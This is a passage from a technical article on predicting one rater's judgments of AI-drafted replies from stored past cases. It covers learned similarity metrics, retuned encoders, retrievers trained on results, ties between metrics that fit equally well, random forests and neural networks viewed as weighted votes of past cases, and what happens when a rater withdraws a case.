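The nonlinear map was a small neural network, which can represent patterns that a projection can't. It did worse on both tests, probably because it overfitted. The other two alternatives did about as well as the projection on natural triplets but lost more than seven points on hard ones. A designer who tested only on natural triplets would have had no reason to prefer the distance.

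With about 50 labelled triplets per topic, the projection became more accurate than Blair and colleagues' other remedy, a retuned encoder, and its accuracy levelled off near 1,000 triplets. Fifty triplets are too few to determine the projection's 15,360 parameters, but they evidently get it roughly right, which is enough to rank two statements.

One rater could easily supply fifty comparisons, but these votes came from many participants in the same discussion. Blair and colleagues fitted each projection to some participants and tested it on others, so L captured what divided people on that topic, while each person's own text provided the information specific to them. A single rater's comparisons would all start from the same few anchors and might provide little information about the rest of the space. The test also covered one topic at a time, whereas a rater's drafts may cover dozens.

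Part of the gain on natural triplets may come from learning which statements are popular. One of the abortion surveys had only five statements, so test participants must have rated the same ones as training participants. Popularity can't explain the gain on hard triplets, though, because GPT-4o wrote those comparison texts and nobody voted on them.

Soft voting needs distances that reflect how strongly a person likes something, as well as which of two things they prefer. Three of the surveys recorded ratings from 0 to 6. After projection, the rank correlation between similarity and rating rose from 0.42 to 0.72 on one abortion survey, but only from 0.25 to 0.33 on a survey about how chatbots should personalise their answers.

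### Retuning the encoder

When there are no votes on a topic, a designer can change the encoder itself. Blair and colleagues had language models write opinions on 2,000 political and social issues and turn them into hard triplets for training. For an anchor a, an agreeing text p and a reversed text q, training reduces

loss = log(1 + exp(−(cos(a, p) − cos(a, q))))

Blair and colleagues prove that reducing the weight on the nuisance part of the embedding lowers the average loss on such triplets. Let λ be that weight, so that the margin between p and q is the preference part plus λ times the nuisance part. Ordinary cosine has λ = 1. On hard triplets the nuisance part favours the wrong text on average, and any λ with 0 ≤ λ < 1 gives a lower average loss than λ = 1.

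In the earlier example with made-up coordinates, stance contributed 0.16 to the margin and wording contributed −0.37, so the ranking becomes correct once λ falls below 0.43. The loss falls from 0.80 at λ = 1 to 0.62 at λ = 0 and 0.46 at λ = −1, but an encoder with λ = −1 would treat different wording as a sign of agreement. Blair and colleagues therefore stopped training well before the loss reached its minimum. They used 750 triplets and 46 training steps, which took under 20 minutes on a single GPU.

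| Encoder | Natural, before (%) | Natural, after (%) | Hard, before (%) | Hard, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 68.6 | 48.3 | 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 63.0 | 26.7 | 78.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 61.1 | 6.3 | 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8 | 58.6 | 8.2 | 27.4 |

The gains on hard triplets are large because the test triplets were made the same way as the training triplets. The gains on natural triplets are small, but they are a better guide to practice. Even after tuning, two of the four encoders picked the reversed text most of the time. The tuned sentence-T5-XL did better than the original for 51.6 per cent of participants and worse for 31.2 per cent, so a designer who adopts it for one rater risks making the predictions worse.

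Tuning on political stance had no clear benefit on the chatbot survey, which is probably the closest of the 11 datasets to judging draft replies. Accuracy over all the survey's triplets fell from 69.7 to 65.9 per cent, while the average participant's accuracy rose by 0.4 points. Such tuning may not help an encoder capture what people want from a chatbot. A designer could instead write hard triplets for the rater's own criteria, for example by grouping a plain reply with another plain reply on a different subject and a pompous reply on the same subject.

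When Blair and colleagues let wording and stance agree in the training triplets, as the two usually do in real discussions, accuracy on hard triplets reached only 59.3 per cent. This suggests that most of the improvement comes from deliberately setting wording against stance. A few labelling errors do little harm. With the labels swapped in 10 per cent of the training triplets, accuracy was 68.5 per cent on natural triplets and 77.1 per cent on hard ones. With 30 per cent swapped, accuracy on hard triplets fell to 64.1 per cent.

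Combining the two remedies, by fitting a projection on top of the tuned encoder, gave a score of 78.0 per cent on natural triplets, barely more than the projection alone, and 87.4 per cent on hard ones. When votes are available, most of the practical gain comes from the projection.

### Training a retriever on results

All the methods so far need someone to judge drafts, compare them or correct a list. A program can also learn which past cases are useful by testing which ones improve its output. Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (2024) did this in *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*, when most personalised systems used untrained retrievers. They gave a language model one document from a user's history, measured how well the model then did a task for that user, and trained the retriever to favour documents that led to good results.

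Their first method uses reinforcement learning. The retriever picks a document at random, with higher-scoring documents more likely, and the reward is the improvement over the document the untrained retriever would have chosen. Their second method tries up to 16 documents for each request and trains the retriever to match its scores to the results. NCA is closely related to the first method. If the "output" is a copied judgment, with a reward of 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the expected reward equals the NCA score.

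Salemi and colleagues started from Contriever and tested both methods on seven tasks. Accuracy in identifying which paper an author had cited rose from 63.6 per cent to 65.5 with the first method and 66.8 with the second. Both methods also reduced errors in predicting star ratings and slightly improved headlines and paraphrased tweets. Neither helped with film tags, and both made scholarly titles slightly worse. One method improved email subjects, while the other made them worse.

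Training a second model to choose a retriever for each request gave better results. It could pick word matching, recency, Contriever, either trained retriever, or no past documents. The stronger version, which read the answers each option produced before choosing, raised accuracy on film tags from 39.6 per cent with Contriever to 43.0 and cut the average error on star ratings from 0.299 to 0.264. The better of the two trained retrievers had an average error of 0.286 on star ratings.

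These gains required a lot of data. The smallest task had 4,821 training examples, drawn from many users, and the largest had 20,000. A program with a few hundred judgments from one rater could use the same kind of reward, but it would have to fit a few weights rather than train a whole retriever.

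## When several metrics fit the same past choices

A metric that compares drafts by unsupported claims alone predicts all six judgments in the running example correctly, but other metrics may too. Suppose the program also records whether a draft is about tax. The rejected drafts (A, B and C) and the new draft are about tax, while the approved drafts (D, E and F) are not.

Topic alone also predicts all six choices correctly in the leave-one-out test. For any tax draft, two of the three nearest neighbours are the other tax drafts, which the rater rejected. For any other draft, at least two of the three are approved. But the two metrics give different predictions for the new draft. Its nearest neighbours by topic are A, B and C, so the prediction is rejection, while its nearest neighbours by unsupported claims are still D, E and F, so the prediction is approval.

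The rater may object to unsupported claims, or to how the assistant writes about tax. We can't tell which from the record, because every tax draft so far has had at least three unsupported claims and every other draft has had at most one. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for situations like this, in which many models fit the data about equally well. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film (*Systemizing Multiplicity*, 2025).

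### Second-order induction

Argenziano and Gilboa study this problem, which they call second-order induction. First-order induction means predicting a new case from similar past cases, and second-order induction means learning from those same past cases which attributes make cases similar. For example, a child might expect two cars of the same colour to be equally good, while an adult has learned from experience that the make matters more.

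The simplest model comes from an earlier version of their work, *Second-Order Induction* (2018). Every attribute has the value 0 or 1, and so does its weight. Two cases are similar if they match on every attribute with weight 1. The predicted chance of approval is the share of approvals among the similar cases, or 0.5 if there are none. To judge a set of attributes J, the program runs a leave-one-out test on the n past cases and calculates

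score(J) = (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² + c|J|

where ŷᵢ is the prediction for case i, yᵢ is the actual judgment, |J| is the number of attributes in J, and c is a small cost per attribute. The lowest score wins. The cost reflects the effort of keeping track of an attribute and the risk of overfitting.

To apply this to the six drafts, we can turn claims into "more than one unsupported claim" and length into "over 400 words".

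| Attributes used | Error | Score | Predicted chance of approval, new draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Length | 0.22 | 0.22 + c | 0.25 |
| Claims | 0 | c | 1 |
| Topic | 0 | c | 0 |
| Claims and topic | 0 | 2c | 0.5 |
| Claims and length | 0.04 | 0.04 + 2c | 1 |

For any c between 0 and 0.36, claims alone and topic alone tie for the best score. Using both fits the past choices equally well but doubles the penalty, and it gives no real prediction for the new draft because no past draft matches it on both. Adding length to claims makes the fit worse, because E is then the only short draft with few unsupported claims and there is no similar draft to predict it from.

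Two attributes can fit past choices equally well and still give different predictions. Argenziano and Gilboa construct a record of 12 cases in which the error is 0.2 using either attribute alone, 0.33 using both, and 0.30 using neither. For four of those 12 cases, one of the two best metrics gives a 0.8 chance of a positive outcome and the other gives 0.2.

### Many cases or many attributes

Such ties disappear with enough cases and a fixed list of attributes. Suppose the rater rejects a draft exactly when it has more than one unsupported claim, and future drafts are spread evenly over the four combinations of claims and topic. The rater will then approve half the tax drafts and half the others. The topic metric will therefore predict about 0.5 for every draft, and its error will stay near 0.25 however long the record grows, while the claims metric will have zero error.

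Argenziano and Gilboa prove that if the judgment depends only on the recorded attributes, and the cases are independent draws from one source, the best metrics almost certainly end up using exactly the attributes that affect the judgment. When the weights are continuous, the best metrics can still differ in their weights, but they all put large weights on those attributes. Only very close cases then influence a prediction, so the metrics' predictions agree.

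A rater whose tastes change breaks the first condition, unless the date is one of the attributes. More data also can't separate two attributes that always occur together. Two designers could then give different reasons for the same predictions and not notice until a draft had only one of the attributes.

When there are many attributes and few cases, some attributes fit by luck. An irrelevant attribute that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for each of six drafts has a 2 in 64 chance of perfectly separating the approved drafts from the rejected ones. If a designer records 100 such attributes, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one fits perfectly and an 82 per cent chance that at least two do.

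Suppose the number of cases stays fixed while we add more and more attributes whose values are never too predictable. By the corresponding theorem, the probability that two sets with no attribute in common tie for the best score then approaches 1. The theorem requires at least two cases with each judgment, because nearest-neighbour prediction can only copy the judgments of other cases. If the rater has rejected just one draft, no choice of attributes can predict that rejection from the other drafts.

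Argenziano and Gilboa use these results to explain why reasonable people with the same information can disagree. Insurers assessing the risk of car theft have many past cases and few relevant attributes to consider, so they should reach similar conclusions. Historians studying revolutions have few cases and can always suggest another attribute that might explain them, so they may disagree.

For one rater and a short list of attributes, chance fits are a minor concern. With 20 drafts, an irrelevant attribute has only about a 1 in 524,000 chance of fitting perfectly. The greater danger is that two plausible attributes happen to have occurred together so far, as in the example.

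### Why the best metric is hard to find

Even when one set of attributes is best, finding it can take too long. There are 1,024 sets to score with 10 attributes and about a trillion with 40. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that the problem is NP-hard if the number of attributes is unlimited, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

The proof starts from set cover, which is already known to be hard. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether some k sets in a given collection together contain every element. The proof turns each set into an attribute and each element into an approved case, which has the value 1 on an attribute if the element belongs to that set. It then adds a rejected case with 0 on every attribute, and enters every case twice so that each has a match. A metric predicts all the judgments correctly only if every approved case differs from the rejected ones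 on some chosen attribute, which means that the chosen sets cover every element. If c is small enough, finding the best metric therefore means finding the smallest cover.

The shortcut of adding one attribute at a time, keeping whichever helps most, can miss the best set. In the driving example, the city and the side of the road together determine whether the driver is on the legal side, but neither predicts anything alone.

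The difficulty comes from the fixed penalty, which jumps from 0 to c as soon as an attribute gets any weight. Argenziano and Gilboa say that their proof does not carry over directly to smoother penalties, such as those a designer might add to NCA. But when several separate sets of weights fit well, smooth training can settle on any of them, depending on where it starts.

### One rater and a large embedding

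A pretrained embedding typically gives one rater's record more attributes than cases. Suppose the rater has judged 300 drafts, each with an embedding x of 768 numbers. We want weights w such that w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries, is 1 for every approved draft and 0 for every rejected one. This gives 300 equations in 768 unknowns. They always have a solution if the embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, which is normally true for 300 different texts.

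We can then define the distance between two drafts as the difference in their values of w·x. Any two approved drafts are at distance zero, as are any two rejected drafts, so the metric gets a perfect score on the leave-one-out test. But the equations leave 468 of the 768 unknowns free. Unless the new draft's embedding is a weighted sum of the stored ones, some solutions give it the value 1 and others give it the value 0. So for almost any new draft, some metrics with perfect leave-one-out scores predict approval and others predict rejection.

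Wang and colleagues proved an impossibility result for comparisons between pairs that has a similar cause, and almost every finite set of items meets its condition. Training software will still return a single metric, because it stops early or penalises large weights. Which of the metrics that fit the past choices perfectly it returns then depends more on the software's settings than on the rater's judgments.

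### How one judgment counts twice

If a program learns its metric, a new judgment can also change how much weight earlier judgments get. In *Learning What is Similar* (2018), Argenziano and Gilboa illustrate this with the fall of the Soviet bloc. Attempts to break away had failed in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Poland's succeeded in 1989, after the Soviet Union had adopted glasnost, its policy of openness. Someone who counted all three cases equally would have put the chance of another success at one in three. But Poland's success was also evidence that glasnost mattered, and Poland's was the only attempt since glasnost, so the record for comparable attempts became one success out of one.

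In *Similarity Nash Equilibria in Statistical Games*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2023) report that the squared leave-one-out errors add up to 1.5 if the metric ignores glasnost and 0.25 if the metric includes it. If Poland had failed too, ignoring glasnost would have given no error, and nobody would have had a reason to treat the earlier failures as out of date.

The same thing happens if the rater judges the new draft in our example and approves it. The topic metric's error rises from 0 to 0.19 while the claims metric's stays at 0, which breaks the tie. A program committed to the topic metric would raise its predicted chance of approval for the next tax draft without unsupported claims from 0 to only 0.25. A program that relearns its metric would raise it to 1, because A, B and C are no longer precedents for such a draft. A rejection would instead have favoured the topic metric, and D, E and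 F would have stopped counting as precedents.

One judgment can also have too much influence. Suppose a rater has judged 25 drafts without jokes, approving 20 and rejecting five, and then rejects the first draft that contains a joke. With c = 0, the program starts to use jokes as an attribute, and the predicted chance of approval for the next draft with a joke falls to 0. If the rater approves that draft, the program stops using that attribute, and the predicted chance for the next one rises to 0.78.

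This follows from two of Argenziano and Gilboa's theorems, which apply when the earlier record has at least three judgments of each kind. The first case with a new attribute makes that attribute relevant only if the case's outcome is the rarer one in the record. A single contrary case can then make the attribute irrelevant again. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that Barack Obama's election in 2008 was such a contrary case, and that it led people to stop using race to predict who could become president.

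People may respond to precedents that way, but a preference predictor should be steadier. A penalty of c = 0.02 would be enough to make the program ignore the first rejected joke and start using the attribute after a second rejection.

### Ways to break a tie

The usual advice is to prefer fewer attributes. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that on most noisy data in table form, models that use very few variables do about as well as complicated ones, so following this advice should reduce accuracy only slightly. The advice assumes that the rater's taste depends on few things, and it rules out using claims and topic together. But it doesn't help the designer choose between claims and topic, since each is a single attribute. The count also depends on how the designer defines the attributes. If the designer split "unsupported claims" into two attributes,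 one for statistics and one for quotations, the advice might favour topic only because of that split.

The designer can also ask the rater which attribute matters, but this assumes that the rater knows. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, then say how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between a person's stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, and most of them could say which one.

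Parents choosing schools did less well. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, parents' stated weights implied a different choice from their fitted weights in 16 per cent of cases, and a second self-report measure had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the fitted weights. Our rater also faces a harder question than the people choosing homes. Morris and colleagues varied the attributes from one choice to the next, whereas our rater has never seen a tax draft without unsupported claims and so may not know whether the topic or the claims were annoying.

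It is usually better to show the rater a draft on which the tied metrics disagree. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, illustrate this with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could label those photographs perfectly by recognising either the animals or the backgrounds. Labelling one photograph of a cow in a desert shows which classifier is right. Their method trains several classifiers that agree on the labelled examples but differ as much as possible on unlabelled ones, then asks for labels where they differ most. In tests where a misleading feature matched the original labels perfectly, the method did better with four such added labels than two ordinary retraining methods did with 128.

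In our example, the draft to ask about is a tax reply with no unsupported claims, which the new draft already is. If it weren't, the designer could make one by removing the four unsupported claims from draft A, leaving its topic and most of its wording unchanged. Using a constructed draft assumes that the rater judges it as they would a real one. The rater may also answer wrongly by mistake. If that happens 10 per cent of the time, and both metrics were equally plausible beforehand, one answer leaves a 10 per cent chance of choosing the wrong metric. Two independent answers that agree reduce it to about 1 per cent.

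Asking only one question also relies on one of the two metrics being right. The rater might reject only tax drafts that contain unsupported claims, perhaps because mistakes about tax are expensive. They would then approve the clean tax draft, and the program would wrongly treat topic as irrelevant. The program could catch this error by also asking about a draft on another subject with several unsupported claims, which the rater would approve.

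When the rater isn't available, the program can average the predictions of the tied metrics. Argenziano and Gilboa ask whether it would be more rational to take all the best metrics into account than to pick one, but leave the question open. For the new draft the average is 0.5, which at least reflects the uncertainty. But averaging gives each tied metric equal weight, so the result depends on which metrics the designer listed. If the designer had also recorded "mentions a tax form" and "mentions a deadline", and both matched topic in all six drafts, three metrics would predict rejection and one approval. The average would fall to 0.25 without any new evidence about the rater.

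The program can instead abstain and show the rater both sets of precedents and why they conflict. This makes sense when a wrong prediction is worse than an interruption. It works only if the program considers a limited range of metrics, such as those based on a few named attributes. If it considered every projection of a 768-number embedding that fits 300 judgments, it would find a conflict over almost every new draft and hardly ever make a prediction.

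## Whether a learned metric is a trained model

A program that fits its metric to the rater's choices first learns from them which differences between cases matter, then counts the same choices as votes. The first step is training, so a learned metric may amount to a trained preference model, even though counting the votes is ordinary case lookup.

Argenziano and Gilboa describe the distinction in statistical terms. The prediction is non-parametric, meaning that it uses the whole record each time instead of a fixed set of numbers that summarises it. Fitting the similarity function is parametric, because it means estimating one weight for each of m attributes. A linear reward model for the same attributes would also have m weights. In the example with six drafts, the reward model and the metric were much alike. The reward model had a weight of 0 on length and −1 on unsupported claims, and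 the metric with the best leave-one-out result gave no weight to length and compared drafts by their unsupported claims.

### Turning a reward model into a metric

A designer can turn any reward model into a metric. If r(x) is the model's score for draft x, the distance between two drafts can be the difference between their scores:

d(x, x′) = |r(x) − r(x′)|

The precedents for a new draft are then the past drafts with the closest scores. If the rater approved the high-scoring drafts and rejected the low-scoring ones, the vote will nearly always match the result of a cut-off on the score. The two can differ near the cut-off, where the neighbours include both approved and rejected drafts.

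In the example, D and E score 0, F scores −1, B scores −3, A scores −4 and C scores −5. With k = 3, the program approves any draft with zero or one unsupported claim and rejects any draft with three or more. With two unsupported claims, three drafts tie for third place, and the result depends on which one is counted. A cut-off at −2 would give the same results, but the program also cites D, E and F as precedents for the new draft.

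The construction works as well for a reward model with billions of parameters. The list of precedents would look like evidence from the rater's own record, although the reward model had selected every case on it. A careful reader might notice this, because drafts can have the same score for unrelated reasons. For example, a curt apology might be listed as a precedent for a long summary with one mistake. A learned projection with twenty dimensions would be harder to detect this way, because its precedents resemble the new draft in more respects.

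A similarity-weighted vote of past cases can exactly match the predictions of a random forest, a popular kind of trained model. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the cases. Each tree sorts a new item into a group and predicts the average label of the training cases in that group, and the forest averages the trees' predictions. In *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022) measure a past case's similarity to a new item as the case's share of the item's group, averaged over the trees. They prove that votes weighted by this similarity reproduce the forest's predictions exactly for items outside the trees' training samples.

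A random forest is a trained model, and it is also a weighted vote of past cases. In a forest of two trees, for example, the new draft might share a group with D and E in the first tree, and with B, E and F in the second. The trees predict 1 and 2/3, so the forest predicts their average, 0.83. In the equivalent vote, D has a weight of 1/4, E has 1/4 + 1/6, and B and F have 1/6 each. The approved drafts hold 10/12 of the total weight, which is also 0.83.

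Learned metrics can also be about as accurate as the best trained models. *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used NCA to train a neural network instead of a linear projection. The resulting method, ModernNCA, still predicts with the soft nearest-neighbour rule. On 300 tabular datasets, it performed about as well as CatBoost, the leading method based on decision trees, ranking first in classification and just behind CatBoost in regression. A version with a linear projection and the same voting rule only matched an ordinary neural network, so much of the improvement came from better training of the metric.

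Later comparisons put ModernNCA slightly lower. *MultiTab* (2025) counts it among the best methods on 196 datasets. In *TabArena* (2025), the best version of ModernNCA had an Elo rating of 1435, against 1489 for CatBoost and 1569 for RealMLP, a neural network that does not look up cases. On the usual Elo scale, CatBoost would beat ModernNCA in about 58 per cent of comparisons.

A designer can find out how much a program's predictions depend on the metric by shrinking the store of cases. With the claims metric, D and B alone are enough to predict the other four drafts correctly. When Geirhos and colleagues cut a store of 1.28 million photographs to one for each category, accuracy fell from 83.6 per cent to 59 per cent, still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. Most of that accuracy evidently came from the embedding, although it was a general-purpose one. If a rater's program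 predicts nearly as well from two cases as from 300, its predictions depend mainly on the metric, and a long list of precedents adds little support.

### Whether retrieved cases explain a prediction

Past cases that decide a prediction by voting explain it in the sense that changing them can change the prediction. But a program can also show similar cases next to a prediction that a neural network made by itself. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) calls this arrangement a twin system, in which a nearest-neighbour search based on the network's learned weights finds cases to explain the network's answer. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, argued that neighbours found in a network's layers are explanations that people can easily understand, though an explanation that is easy to understand can still be wrong about what produced the answer.

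Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, tested such neighbours on 1,000 test images from each of two collections, using the network's last layer to find each test image's most similar training image. The training image's label matched the network's answer for 99.8 per cent of the test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 88.1 per cent of those from CIFAR-10, which has small photographs of ten kinds of object. Looking up cases with the network's own metric thus came close to reproducing the network's answers.

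They then removed between 1 and 20 of a test image's nearest neighbours and retrained the network from scratch. On MNIST, this changed at most 1 per cent of 500 predictions, probably because many other training images provided the same information.

On CIFAR-10, between 19 and 23 per cent of predictions changed, but random differences between training runs may well have caused most of those changes, so they don't show that the neighbours mattered more. Removing one neighbour changed about as many predictions as removing twenty, and the retrained network's loss went down on about 70 per cent of the images. Retraining without removing anything would have shown how many predictions change from random differences alone.

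Recent work on language models also gives reasons for caution. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) used 35 fine-tuned models to compare 12 ways of scoring how much each training document contributed to an output. Some methods measured embedding similarity, and others used gradients, which show how training on a document would change the output. The two kinds of method ranked the documents almost independently. When they used one kind to predict which of two documents the other would rank higher, they were right at most 65 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They don't show which kind is right, because they did not retrain the models with documents removed.

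Studies that did retrain are more encouraging about gradient-based methods. *DATE-LM* (2025) put false facts into the training data, for example by changing Italy to Canada, then removed the ten examples ranked highest for each subject and retrained. The model repeated the false facts less often when attribution methods, rather than simpler baselines, had chosen which examples to remove. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on controlled selections of data and found that the supposedly influential examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or grammatical feature in question.

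Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by using the network only for the embedding and basing the prediction on the neighbours. They report that a few training cases can account for each prediction, with no loss of accuracy compared with the original network. A preference predictor with a learned metric works the same way. Its precedents determine the prediction, but other cases may have influenced which precedents were selected, and the list of precedents doesn't show those cases.

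### What the stored judgments still control

A learned metric differs from a reward model in that the rater's judgments are stored outside it. If someone reverses every approval and rejection in the store, a prediction of p under the soft rule immediately becomes 1 − p. With the claims metric, the new draft's predicted chance of approval falls from 0.96 to 0.04. Reversing the labels in a reward model's training file doesn't change its predictions until someone retrains the model.

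Refitting the metric after the reversal would not change it, at least under NCA. NCA's score depends only on whether two cases have the same judgment, and reversing all the judgments does not change which cases match. The metric therefore shows that unsupported claims matter to this rater, but not whether the rater likes or dislikes them. The same is true of a metric built from a reward model, since r and −r give identical distances. An exception is Blair and colleagues' projection, which they fitted on the assumption that people prefer statements close to their own views.

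This difference is real but small. One approved draft and one rejected draft are enough to supply the missing direction, as D and B did above. A reward model mostly learns which properties matter and how much, and a learned metric contains that information too.

The soft rule takes an average, so its predictions also always lie between the lowest and highest stored judgments. The linear reward model gives a draft with 20 unsupported claims a score of −20, although the worst draft in the record scored −5. The vote predicts only another rejection. If the rater gives marks out of seven and has never gone above five, no new draft can get a predicted six. The program therefore underrates excellent drafts, but an AI system searching for the draft with the best prediction also can't find one predicted to score higher than any the rater has judged.

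Finally, deleting a stored case still removes its vote at once, although the metric may need attention too.

### When the rater's taste changes

Changing the stored judgments can only affect predictions along the differences the metric measures. Suppose the rater stops minding unsupported claims and approves two drafts with four of them each. The next draft with four unsupported claims has those two and A as its nearest neighbours, so the program predicts approval by two votes to one. The prediction changes without retraining because the metric still separates drafts by their unsupported claims.

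Suppose the rater begins to dislike long replies instead. If a 150-word reply and a 520-word reply both have no unsupported claims, the claims metric puts them at distance zero from each other. Any stored case is then equally far from the two replies, so they get the same prediction whatever judgments the store contains.

More data doesn't help a frozen metric that ignores length. Suppose the rater approves ten new short replies and rejects ten new long ones, all without unsupported claims. With the six original drafts still in the store, the soft rule gives every such reply a 0.56 chance of approval, whether it has 150 words or 520. A person reading the record would see that the rater prefers short replies, but the program can't use that pattern until the designer refits the metric. A reward model that ignores length has the same problem, so on this point the frozen metric behaves like a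 trained model.

A very small weight on length would be enough for the k-nearest-neighbour rule, because it would break the ties between replies with no unsupported claims. It would hardly affect the soft rule, however. If the weight were 0.01 of its value in the scaled metric, a difference of 370 words would reduce a case's vote by only 9 per cent. Giving every feature some weight, even one that hasn't mattered so far, is therefore sensible when the list of features is short. This is harder with an embedding, because hundreds of small weights add up to a lot of noise.

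Projections make the limit more severe. Blair and colleagues' projection keeps 20 directions of a 768-number embedding, so two texts that differ only in the other 748 directions always get the same prediction. A pretrained embedding can also miss differences. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the embedding itself may need updating if the kind of images changes greatly.

### Neural networks as kernel machines

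A trained model may seem different in kind from case lookup because it can throw its training cases away. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that the difference is smaller than it looks. Gradient descent is the standard way to train neural networks. It repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters by a small step that reduces the error on the training cases. Domingos proves that in the limit of very small steps, the trained model's output equals

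f(x) = Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b

Here K measures how similar the new item x is to training case xᵢ, aᵢ is that case's coefficient, and b is the model's output for x before training. A model that predicts from weighted similarities is called a kernel machine.

The proof follows a single output through training. A step that corrects the error on case xᵢ changes the parameters, and this also shifts the output for x. The shift is proportional to

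Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ)

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x would respond to a small change in each parameter at time t. If the same parameters affect both outputs in the same way, correcting one corrects the other. Adding up the shifts over all cases and all of training gives

f(x) = b − Σ ∫ L′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

where L′ᵢ(t) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for case i, and is negative while that output is too low. K is the total of Kₜ over training, and aᵢ is the average of −L′ᵢ(t), with more weight on the times when Kₜ was large.

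A model with one parameter shows how this differs from nearest-neighbour voting. Let x be a draft's number of unsupported claims minus two, so drafts A to F have x values of 2, 1, 3, −2, −2 and −1. The target y is 1 for an approved draft and −1 for a rejected one. The model is f(x) = wx, and the loss is half the squared error. One training step of size 0.01 from w = 0 gives w = −0.11. The new draft has x = −2, so its score is 0.22.

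Each past draft contributes 0.01 · yᵢxᵢx to that score. C contributes 0.06, more than any other draft, although it has the most unsupported claims and so is least like the new one. Its similarity to the new draft and its label are both negative, so its rejection raises the new draft's score. The three rejected drafts together contribute 0.12 of the 0.22, but nothing to the nearest-neighbour vote on claims with k = 3.

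The main objection to the theorem is that the coefficients depend on the new item, which Domingos acknowledges. In the one-parameter model, Kₜ stays the same throughout training, so each past draft has the same coefficient for every new draft. In a neural network, Kₜ changes. One new item may resemble case i mainly early in training, when the error on that case is large, and another mainly later, when the error is small, so case i has a different coefficient for each.

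Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, point out that the usual definition of a kernel machine rules out changing coefficients. They give an exact kernel equivalence for classifiers, under conditions that include the untrained network having the same output for every input. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find such coefficients hard to interpret. They note that the network's rate of change at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine, but this is a weaker claim than saying the finished network is one.

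In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) extended the result to training methods that engineers use, such as Adam, with realistic step sizes. Their formula describes the average output over random training runs, with an error proportional to the step size. They also stress that the kernel changes during training and depends on the data.

By the theorem, a reward model's score is also a sum of contributions from past cases, so relying on past cases doesn't distinguish case lookup from a reward model. But a reward model's similarity K depends on the path that training takes, which the judgments help determine. Domingos shows that one can even move the loss into the kernel, which gives every case the same coefficient and puts the judgments inside the similarity score. Changing one judgment can then change all the similarities, and finding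 the new prediction generally means training again, whereas with a fixed metric the same change affects only one vote.

The sum also describes the model's output, not how the model computes it. Listing the contributions requires the training cases and a record of the parameters throughout training. The model runs without either, so a rater who objects to one contribution can't simply delete it.

### Whose data fitted the metric

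How much a learned metric resembles a trained preference model depends mostly on whose data the designer used to fit it. The choice of data also determines what the designer must redo when the rater withdraws a case.

| Whose data fitted the metric | Example | After the rater withdraws a case | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Weights set by hand | Delete the case | Recompute any scaling or hub correction that used it |
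| Strangers' text | Pretrained embedding | Delete the case | The embedding model's training data included the rater's text |
| Other raters' choices | Projection fitted to other people's votes | Delete the case | If one of those other raters withdraws a choice, refit the metric for everyone |
| This rater's choices | Weights fitted with NCA | Delete the case and refit the metric | None |

The first two kinds of metric contain nothing about this rater's preferences. The third contains a trained model of what people in general care about, and only the fourth contains a trained model of this rater. A metric chosen from 25 pretrained embeddings by accuracy on the rater's past choices is also of the fourth kind, because withdrawing a case could change which embedding is chosen.

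The earlier choice between claims and topic shows why the last row requires a refit. The two tied on the six original drafts, and the rater's approval of the new draft, a tax reply with no unsupported claims, broke the tie in favour of claims. If the rater later withdraws that approval and the program deletes the case but keeps the metric, it will still predict approval for the next tax draft without unsupported claims, citing D, E and F. The six remaining judgments support a rejection equally well, so the withdrawn judgment still decides the prediction, even though it is no longer among the precedents.

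*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) reports lasting traces of this sort in a classifier for images of skin conditions, which combined an ordinary trained network with an editable store of labelled cases. After the researchers deleted a tenth of the cases from the store and left the network alone, substantial signs remained that those cases had been in the training data. Plain nearest-neighbour lookup allowed clean deletion but predicted less accurately. A metric with a handful of weights should retain far less than a whole network, but the tax example shows that even a little can change a prediction.

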